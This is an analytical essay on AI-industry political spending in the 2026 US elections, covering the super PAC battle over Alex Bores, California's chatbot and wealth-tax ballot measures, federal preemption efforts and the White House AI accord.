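In November 2025, Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores had been a computer engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir, which he says he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. He had also written the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required AI developers to publish a safety plan and hold back models that posed unreasonable risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*.

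The network promised to keep Bores out of Congress and to oppose politicians elsewhere who played "political games" with American leadership in AI. Pro-regulation groups then backed him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that by mid-June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million.

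The published totals for the race differ mainly because they cover different groups. Rogelberg counted $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him from all the AI-related super PACs. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to count $21.3 million from Leading the Future and Public First alone. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Leading the Future's share at just over $8.1 million, which leaves about $13.2 million of Sledge's total for Public First. Other reports put Public First's spending at $12 million or $15 million, so its exact share is uncertain, but Bores's defenders outspent his attackers by more than two to one.

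Little of the attack on Bores was about AI regulation. *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, a voter's account of the race in Dollars & Sense, describes a mailbox full of left-wing-sounding flyers that condemned him for having worked at Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote in a field of five. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, but that he finished within a few thousand votes of winning. If Calvin is right, the attack may have helped Bores by making him better known. But his allies' $19 million and his own campaigning could also explain the rise. Lasher had help too, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former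 mayor. Because there was so much money on every side, it isn't possible to tell from this race alone what any of it achieved.

### One advocate or the whole policy?

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as LegiPlex's *Micah Lasher Authored &amp; Sponsored Legislation* confirms. On data centres he was stricter than Bores.

| | Alex Bores | Micah Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Wrote it | Co-sponsored it |
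| Moratorium on data centres | Did not support it | Supported it |
| AI in his published platform | A detailed plan for Congress, released in February 2026 | No section on AI in April 2026 |
| Support from AI-funded super PACs | $18–19 million | None of the large networks |

Manhattan voters still had a candidate who supported strict AI policy, Lasher, but they no longer had Bores, a well-known advocate of it. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Ball thought Lasher's support for a moratorium could make him worse for the industry than Bores.

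The two candidates gave AI different priority, though. Bores made it central to his campaign, with a plan that covered advanced models, deepfakes, privacy, children's safety, data centres and jobs, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The Micah Lasher campaign's *Platform and Policies* had twelve sections in April, on subjects from housing to foreign policy, and none was about AI. A member of Congress can sponsor only so many bills and master only so many subjects. Even if Lasher votes exactly as Bores would have done, voters who wanted someone to spend a career on AI rules lost that option.

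The loss matters less if other specialists run elsewhere. In an interview published before the primary, Molly White said one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). She thought the super PACs were mainly trying to send a message to other candidates. If she was right, the race would have had its largest effect on candidates in other races.

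### Where the $79 million went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026. Some reports put the figure at about $250 million because they include roughly $170 million from crypto groups. The $79 million is a lot for a young industry, but it was only about 2% of the $4.0 billion that outside groups had reported spending on congressional races by 13 November, a total given in PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026).

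Leading the Future and Public First accounted for a larger share of outside spending in primaries. They spent $50.7 million there, about 6.5% of the $777 million that all outside groups spent on congressional primaries. More than two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending went to the Bores race.

The Texas primaries show how a super PAC can influence who reaches the November ballot. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, a lawyer running for an open House seat. It paid for nearly half the advertising on his behalf, and he won the nomination. The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission concentrated on open seats and helped three candidates win Republican nominations. Two other candidates it supported expressed views on AI similar to its own on their websites. To tell whether the spending changed the policies available to voters,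 a researcher would also need to know what the candidates' Republican opponents proposed. If Gober's rivals wanted equally light AI rules, his victory would not have changed voters' options on AI policy.

The networks also lost primaries. Leading the Future spent $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, who lost. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on that state's Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). Fox News reported that Leading the Future nevertheless claimed victories in Illinois, North Carolina and Texas.

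White's election-night tally in *Election results* shows why such claims are easy to make. In the primaries for 88 seats, the AI and crypto groups got the result they wanted in 80. But the other eight races, four with mixed results, were expensive, and about 28% of the money had gone to the losing side.

### The retreat before November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with a little over $20 million unspent. In July, when the network had more than $31 million, Axios thought its biggest spending might still be ahead. But Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that by 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of all the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to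 contested general elections.

People who study political money told Sledge that the industry had underestimated public anger about AI and data centres. Another explanation is that money has less effect in a general election, as Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggest. But if the network had wanted only value for money, it would have had even less reason to spend on candidates who were certain to win. Spending in safe seats makes more sense as a reward for allies, or as a way to make new members of Congress remember who helped them.

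Outsiders may not be able to tell exactly how Leading the Future spent its money. Sledge reported that more than $30 million passed through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

The network's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money for Graham across the primary runoff and general election. A day later, Stan put the total at $4.8 million. Late spending reports might explain the difference, but without a breakdown by date it is safest to treat the two figures as a range.

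The next table shows the races White classed as competitive where AI groups spent money and a winner had emerged by the following morning. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Amounts cover the primary and general elections combined unless marked as only one of them.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future | She lost |
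| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | He lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | She lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | She lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | He lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | He won the nomination but not the seat |
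| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from the Guardrails Alliance | She won the nomination but not the seat |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary, from Larsen's group | Rutinel won |
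| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | He won |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The Democrat won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where Ricketts beat an independent. Public First backed a losing Republican in Alabama and opposed a losing Republican in Colorado, though its AI policy was presumably the same in both states. A strong year for Democrats would have produced most of this pattern even without spending by AI groups.

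White's headline result is that AI and crypto groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. That result also needs careful reading, because $64 million of the $74.7 million they spent on losing campaigns in those races was crypto money in Ohio. AI spending in the whole table comes to between $10 million and $11 million, which is too little, and too closely tied to party, to settle whether AI money can win a competitive general election.

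### Advertisements about something else

Most AI super PAC advertisements in Texas did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune describes one that called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Another praised Jessica Steinmann, a House candidate, for promoting "American innovation" and supporting the police. The committees also had general names, such as Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

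This is a sensible way to win an election when the sponsor's subject is unpopular, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Voters who chose Gober because he was a Trump conservative did not endorse light regulation of AI, and many of them probably never learned that AI investors had paid for the advertisement. Candidates do learn who paid, so a nominee may feel grateful or nervous about a policy that the campaign never put to the public.

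Some advertising backfired, and AI money itself became an issue during the primaries. In July, *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* (Weigel, 2026) described how left-wing candidates had been campaigning against the AI industry for months. In New York, Jack Schlossberg told voters that he took no money from AI PACs. Paul Kendrick, a state candidate in Illinois, said he didn't want help from a committee that Meta had funded. Opponents attacked Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Wiener in California for accepting support from Public First, even though the group wants stronger AI rules.

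### How the donors and networks judged it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Stan, Greg Brockman had said in May that he didn't agree with all of the spending decisions of the super PAC Leading the Future, and a month later he told staff that he had no plans for a second gift. Both men had a reason to distance themselves from the super PAC, which had become an embarrassment for OpenAI, but their comments are still useful evidence of what the donors now expect to gain.

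On election night, Leading the Future talked about its support for "strong and smart guardrails" instead of celebrating Bores's defeat. Either network could have used that phrase. Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". In November, Public First described the general election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although some candidates it had supported also lost.

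As Carson argues, and as the pluralist would predict, a threat loses much of its force if the threatened candidate can expect twice as much help as harm. But Public First spent between $12 million and $15 million to protect one candidate this way. Protecting ten would cost at least $120 million, about 1.5 times what all AI super PACs spent in 2026, so a legislator in a less famous race could not count on the same help.

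### Did anyone back down?

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. The most direct evidence of this would be a candidate who withdrew, or a legislator who dropped a bill, after an AI super PAC threatened them. No well-documented case has emerged, though a few come close.

Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, is the closest example of a candidate who softened her position on AI regulation. She had called an attempt to preempt state AI laws "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal". The super PAC Leading the Future then endorsed her, and one of its affiliates spent $292,419 on advertisements for her. When a reporter asked about this, she said that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesman said she had not sought the endorsement. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman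 distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that shortly after the reporter contacted the super PAC, Hoyle's office sent a new statement and then revised it several times. The last version said that the group was building a "broader coalition around AI regulation" and called for clear federal rules so that the United States would not be "left behind".

Her language had moved towards the network's, but she didn't say she now supported preemption. A person can want federal rules and still want states to keep theirs. She was also responding to help rather than a threat, and she was the strong favourite in her primary. Her case is a good example of how a campaign chooses its words when a donor is paying attention, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

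Governor Kathy Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act may be a second case of deterrence. Her amendments reportedly followed a California law that the large AI companies preferred, and a sponsor of the bill blamed pressure from the technology industry, according to Fox News. She rewrote the bill in December 2025, a few weeks after Leading the Future had named Bores as a target. The timing fits deterrence, but it also fits ordinary lobbying, or Hochul thinking the original bill was badly written. The act she signed still imposed safety, transparency and incident-reporting duties (Mintz, 2026). The following July she announced a moratorium on data centres, which the industry disliked even more. Culpepper's idea of quiet politics could explain why she gave way on a technical law but not on an issue that voters could see.

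Other politicians weren't deterred. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of a national data-centre moratorium on 24 June, the day after Bores lost (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state senate, won, and said he would keep working on the subject (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

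State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to a policy expert quoted by Fortune (2026) that June. Fear of the super PACs therefore probably didn't stop AI legislation in general. But the count includes weak bills as well as strict ones, and it can't show how many more legislators would have acted if nobody had threatened them.

Experts disagree about how much politicians feared the AI groups. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, thinks the groups mostly look for "kindred spirits" who already agree with them. After the Bores race, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale. Politicians who believed this had less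 reason to fear the network from July onwards.

### A study that could find deterrence

Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing state senators who had to win a primary in 2026 with colleagues in the middle of a term, who had much less immediate reason to worry about a super PAC. Many states allow this comparison because only some of their senators face voters in a given year. The researchers would record which AI bills each senator sponsored before Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and in the session after it, and rate each bill's strictness without knowing its sponsor.

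In a made-up example, 20% of both groups sponsor a strict AI bill in 2025. A year later the figure is 30% for senators who don't face voters and 22% for those who do. Sponsorship has risen in both groups, so a simple count of bills would suggest that nobody was afraid. But the exposed group rose by 8 points less:

(22% − 20%) − (30% − 20%) = −8 points

Telling 22% from 30% with reasonable confidence would take about 470 senators in each group, so the study would have to cover many states.

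Elections also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to AI donors. A senator facing a primary might sponsor fewer bills of every kind because she is busy campaigning, or more bills that are popular because she wants votes. The researchers should make the same comparison for bills on a similarly popular subject with no hostile super PAC. If the exposed senators fell behind only on AI, fear of the super PACs would be a much better explanation. The gap should also shrink in later sessions if politicians concluded from the Bores race that the threat had faded.

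For congressional candidates, researchers could use saved copies of campaign websites instead of the bill records. They could check whether candidates deleted or weakened AI proposals in the weeks after a network announced spending in their state or a neighbouring district. They should also look at candidates whom the networks didn't attack. Leading the Future picked Bores because he was outspoken, and he responded by talking about AI even more. Deterrence is more likely among candidates who agreed with him but had not yet said so in public. Anonymous interviews with their campaign staff, and with people who considered running but decided against it, might reveal proposals that never reached a website.

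## Ballot measures and laws that rule out later choices

In states with ballot initiatives, supporters of a policy that candidates are afraid to adopt can write the law themselves and put it to voters, but they must collect many signatures in a short time. California formally allows six months, but for the November 2026 election state officials suggested submitting signatures by 17 April so that counties could check a sample before the June deadline, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. A sponsor who got permission to start on 10 February therefore had 66 days to collect 546,651 valid signatures, or about 8,300 a day. At a hypothetical $10 each, they would cost about $5.5 million, not including advertising.

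In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006), Thomas Stratmann compared areas of California that saw different amounts of television advertising about the same ballot measures. He found that advertising on both sides moved votes, and that supporters' advertising worked at least as well as opponents'. Political scientists used to think that money could defeat measures much more easily than pass them, and Elisabeth Gerber reached roughly that conclusion about business groups in *The Populist Paradox* (1999). But spending totals can mislead, because the sponsors of an unpopular measure may spend the most.

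Companies can use initiatives to get laws they want. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other gig-work firms spent $200 million on a successful California measure that exempted them from giving their workers full employment benefits, according to the news site CalMatters. Californians tell pollsters that it's good for voters to be able to make laws, but they also think special interests have too much influence over the process, Klaus and colleagues report.

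### Two measures on children and chatbots

In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, received two bills about companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as they might to a friend. He signed the milder one, SB 243, which requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. He vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064, mainly because he feared it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots, according to Government Technology.

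Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the vetoed bill, then proposed much of it as a ballot measure. Its draft went further than the bill, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI filed a rival measure on 5 December.

The table compares both drafts with the one that replaced them and with the law that the legislature passed. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes Common Sense's draft in *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), and Ballotpedia (2025) explains how legislators could have changed it. The other two drafts are Hiltachk's *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (2025) and the merged *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026).

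| Proposal | Main requirements | Enforcement | Votes needed to change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense's draft | No companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could encourage harmful behaviour; independent audits; no phones or tablets in lessons | State penalties of $25,000 per violation; harmed children could sue for at least three times their losses | Simple majority of legislators |
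| OpenAI's draft | The same duties as SB 243 | Injured people could sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was more | Two-thirds of each house |
| Merged draft | Age estimation, parental controls, independent audits, no advertising targeted at children | Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful violations | Two-thirds of each house |
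| SB 1119, the final law | Age verification, parental controls, time limits, crisis support | Companies are liable if they don't take reasonable measures against harm | Simple majority of legislators |

OpenAI's draft would have given children almost no new protection, because SB 243 was about to take effect anyway. It would mainly have restricted legislators, by making SB 243 much harder to strengthen. They could amend SB 243 by a simple majority, but after a yes vote they would have needed two-thirds of each house, and any change would have had to further the measure's purposes. That was still more flexible than California's default rule. Unless an initiative allows amendments, legislators can't change it without another public vote, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

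Each draft also said that if both passed, only the one with more votes would become law. If 60% of voters had approved Common Sense's measure and 65% had approved OpenAI's, the stricter rules would have failed despite majority approval. CalMatters reports that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative. The stated reason for the measure in OpenAI's draft is that "opponents of AI" were trying to block the existing law.

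### A merged draft that OpenAI could withdraw

On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced that they would support a single measure. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said this was better than confusing voters with two. The merged draft went well beyond SB 243, but it left out the school phone ban and the outright ban on certain chatbots for minors. Children could still sue under SB 243, but not over a breach of the new duties. The state would have kept the full audit reports confidential but published summaries.

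Two groups that had sponsored earlier technology laws wrote to legislators to object to the measure, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. They pointed out that the draft defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury, which leaves out the emotional distress a chatbot might cause. John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, and that the two-thirds rule would make it hard to respond to new dangers. Common Sense answered that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country.

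Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the merged text. Legally, though, the text was an amendment to OpenAI's earlier filing, and its only official sponsor was Thomas Hiltachk, the lawyer who had filed OpenAI's original draft. As sponsor, he could withdraw it without Common Sense's agreement. The California Secretary of State cleared him to start collecting signatures on 10 February (*Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation*, 2026). Two days later, Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), which opposed the measure, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead.

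By then Common Sense had little time to revive its first draft. The state had issued that draft's official title on 26 December, so the group had lost almost seven weeks of signature gathering. A company that feared a strict measure could use such a merger to keep it off the ballot. But there is no evidence that OpenAI planned this, and Common Sense was not set on a public vote. Steyer hoped that the legislature would act first, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

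### The law that replaced the vote

Three legislators, including those who wrote SB 243 and the vetoed bill, proposed new rules, and Common Sense backed them in March in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). The legislature passed the resulting bill, SB 1119, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its supporters call it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him.

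California's new chatbot law requires a company to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies can also be liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. AI companies had a lot of influence on the law's wording. OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

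Californians never voted on any of the chatbot measures, but the law they got may be better than the merged measure would have been. It covers some harms that aren't physical, and legislators can strengthen it by a simple majority. The threat of a ballot measure may have helped it pass, although Newsom's office and the legislature had been working on the subject before either measure existed.

Voters lost the chance to choose Common Sense's stricter ban, though it isn't clear that they wanted it. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Steyer said his group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections. But when Klaus and colleagues asked Californians in summer 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46% were concerned and 43% were not.

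Sponsors also withdrew measures on other subjects late in the process, after collecting enough signatures. On 25 June, the sponsor of a measure to increase ride-hailing companies' liability for sexual misconduct withdrew it, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponent Withdraws Initiative to Expand Liability and Impose Duties on Rideshare Companies* (2026). A measure to restrict political spending by health-care unions was withdrawn by its sponsor the same day.

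### Alexander Oldham's measures

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political campaign experience, filed two stricter AI measures on 1 December 2025. One would have regulated AI developers that are nonprofits or public benefit corporations, which can pursue a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI had recently restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. The other measure would have created a state AI safety commission. CalMatters described a proposal of this type, without naming its sponsor, that would have let commissioners slow or stop work on a model if they suspected a catastrophic risk. This power is close to the "limits on capability" that neither of the main AI election networks has made a priority.

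The state cleared both measures for signature gathering in early February. The state's notices for the two measures show that Oldham withdrew them on 26 February. He later said OpenAI had pressured him into withdrawing them, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which draws on his interview with Politico.

Reporters had discovered that Oldham was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, which made it easy to suspect that a competitor of OpenAI was behind the measures. Oldham says he wrote them himself, with legal help from chatbots, and that they would have applied to every AI company.

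If Oldham's account is right, pressure from a company removed two proposed measures about three weeks after the state had cleared them for signature gathering. That would come closer to limiting the choices that reach voters than anything that happened to a candidate in 2026. But the claim rests largely on his word, and OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask who was behind two measures aimed partly at its own structure. The measures would also have had little chance of reaching the ballot, because Oldham had no campaign organisation and would have needed as many signatures as OpenAI. Showing that the pressure changed what Californians could vote on would require evidence that a donor had been ready to fund the measures.

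### Cheap votes on data centres

Voters went against the data centre industry in nearly all of the 41 local measures in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

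Part of the difference is the cost of getting a measure onto the ballot. In a hypothetical town of 5,000 voters where a petition needs signatures from 10% of them, a few volunteers could collect the required 500 in a weekend. The rules vary by place, and local councils can put some questions to voters without a petition.

These results show that wealthy opponents can't always stop a popular option from reaching the ballot or passing. They don't show what the whole country thinks, because people organise votes where they are already angry. Residents can usually repeal a ban at a later election, but a vote to allow a data centre is harder to reverse because the building will still be there.

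### The wealth tax that reached voters

A tax on large fortunes reached voters in California, although such taxes should be among the options least likely to do so if donors choose first. Proposition 40 would have charged a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of people who had more than $1 billion and lived in the state on 1 January 2026. About 90% of the money would have gone to health care. The state's analysts expected the tax to raise "tens of billions" of dollars, while the union that sponsored it, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, said it would raise $100 billion.

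Newsom tried and failed to negotiate the measure off the ballot, according to *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). The union could resist him because it had money and members of its own. This fits Thomas Ferguson's theory fairly well, since he expects options that threaten all major investors to appear only where ordinary people's organisations can pay for them.

The owners then campaigned openly against the measure. Opponents raised $378.4 million and supporters raised $33.5 million (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). The opponents' total includes money for two countermeasures, Propositions 41 and 42, so not all of it paid for advertisements against the tax. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave about $102 million, more than all the AI super PACs combined spent on congressional elections in 2026.

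Spending against the tax made financial sense for its richest opponents. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so spending $100 million would pay for itself if it cut the tax's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. Few AI regulations would cost one person so much so directly, which may be why the wealth tax drew nearly five times as much money as the whole congressional contest over AI.

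### Why Californians voted no

Proposition 40 lost by 52.8% to 47.2%. It would have passed if about three in every hundred voters had switched from no to yes. A typical contact from a ballot-measure campaign had about that large an effect in Kalla and Broockman's experiments, so the spending could have decided the result. But both sides campaigned, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone with equal budgets.

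Voters also had reasons to reject the tax that didn't come from billionaires. Newsom argued that a state wealth tax would drive rich people and their businesses away. The tax applied to people who had lived in California on a date that had already passed, so nobody could escape it by moving after the election. The bigger danger was that rich residents would leave because they expected another tax, and the state would lose their income taxes. That worry comes from the state's dependence on mobile capital and would exist even without campaign donations.

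Newsom also said he would support a national tax on billionaires, which is harder to avoid by moving. The California Teachers Association, a union whose members could have gained from extra education funding, agreed with him that a one-time tax wouldn't solve the state's budget problems. So did Planned Parenthood's Californian organisation. San Francisco's Democratic committee voted 17 to 4 against the measure, although the state party supported it.

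A union's opposition is good evidence that someone could vote no without being misled by an advertisement. The division on the left probably affected the result too, because Californians who are unsure about a measure look for endorsements they trust. The result therefore doesn't show that voters wanted to leave large fortunes untaxed. Many may have preferred a yearly tax, a higher income tax or a national tax, but none of these was on the ballot.

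### What Proposition 42 ruled out

At the same election, voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which amended the state constitution to ban new state taxes on owning personal property, including shares, business interests, digital assets and intellectual property. The ban doesn't cover real estate or existing income taxes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. The measure also bans retroactive taxes except in a state emergency. It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted when the Associated Press called the result on 13 November, Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports.

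Building a Better California, the committee that Brin had set up, led the campaign for the measure, with support from small-business, senior citizens' and firefighters' groups. Supporters argued that a tax on billionaires' assets could later be extended to everyone's retirement savings. That worry was reasonable, but the ban voters passed protects the largest fortunes as fully as it protects a teacher's pension account.

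The distinction between wealth and income matters for AI because people who become rich from it may be able to keep most of their shares for a long time. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $100 billion owes no California income tax on the gain until she sells. California can still tax her salary, her dividends and the profit from any shares she sells, but it can't introduce a new tax on the shares themselves while she holds them.

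A later vote could reverse this. Californians can amend their constitution again by a simple majority, but the amendment must first get on the ballot. In 2026, a petition for an amendment needed 874,641 signatures, 60% more than a petition for an ordinary law. The requirement changes with turnout in the latest election for governor. Legislators can also put an amendment on the ballot if two-thirds of each house agree. The health-care union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund health care. To succeed, it will now have to persuade voters to undo a ban as well as accept a tax.

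The money spent on the wealth tax may have persuaded some people to vote against the tax in 2026, and it also helped to pass a rule that limits what legislators can offer in future. That limit is a menu effect, although an unusual one, because a majority of voters agreed to it in public.

### Federal preemption

Proposition 42 applies only to California, so an option it rules out there can remain available in New York or Illinois, where voters and legislators may see it differently. Federal preemption could rule it out in every state at once.

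Suppose each of the 50 states has an independent 3% chance of passing a licensing law for AI models in a given year. The chance that at least one state passes such a law is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. If a federal law banned state licensing, only Congress could require licenses, and if its chance of doing so were also 3%, the overall chance would fall from 78% to 3%. The real difference would be smaller because states copy each other. A licensing law in one small state would also not cover most Americans.

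Republicans in Congress came closest to blocking state AI laws in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that part. Republican leaders then tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill and gave up in December.

Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court. Klaus and colleagues note that the order left child safety to the states, so California's chatbot rules were less exposed to these challenges than other laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the federal government needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

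In 2025 OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, wrote approvingly about a federal moratorium on state AI laws. By July 2026 the push for federal legislation was "foundering", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, and Lehane had a new plan, which he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI would help write similar laws in one state after another until they amounted to a national standard. It also endorsed an approach in Illinois that requires outside audits of AI developers. By then the White House had become more interested in regulating the most capable models, according to a news story on Encode AI's website.

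As of December 2026, Congress still hasn't passed a preemption law. Democrats will control both houses from January, so a law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place looks less likely than it did a year ago. A deal with stricter federal rules is possible, because both of the main AI election networks say they want federal rules.

Supporters of preemption have a good argument that one national law would be simpler to follow than 50 state laws. A strong federal law could also protect people in states that would never have passed their own. Preemption narrows voters' options most if Congress overrides state laws without setting any rules itself. A company that wanted to prevent a licensing requirement could then focus on blocking one bill in Congress instead of having to win in California, New York and Illinois.

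Voters could elect a new Congress to repeal the preemption law, but repeal normally takes a House majority, 60 Senate votes and the president's signature. A minority of senators could therefore keep the law in force after most voters had turned against it. Meanwhile, states would be unable to try stricter rules, so voters would have less evidence about whether those rules work.

### Rules agreed without a vote

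Some of the newest American rules for AI are voluntary commitments that AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. These commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, didn't come from an election, a ballot measure or a law. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

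The White House has since set dates for some of the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord includes outside audits, one of the main proposals for governing AI, so it doesn't simply suit companies that want no rules. It also came sooner than a law probably would have. But voters had no chance to compare it with a stricter version, and neither Congress nor any state legislature voted on it. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the same terms, though their leaders and staff had funded opposite sides in the elections.

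The accord doesn't override state laws or stop a candidate from proposing tougher ones. But it could make such proposals less common, since a politician who calls for compulsory audits will now hear that the companies already have auditors. As in the agenda-setter model, a better fallback makes voters less willing to accept a proposal they don't much like, so the accord could also help them resist a weak federal law. The effect will depend on whether the audits find and fix real problems. If the companies stop cooperating, or a later president loses interest, the commitments could lapse without anyone repealing them.
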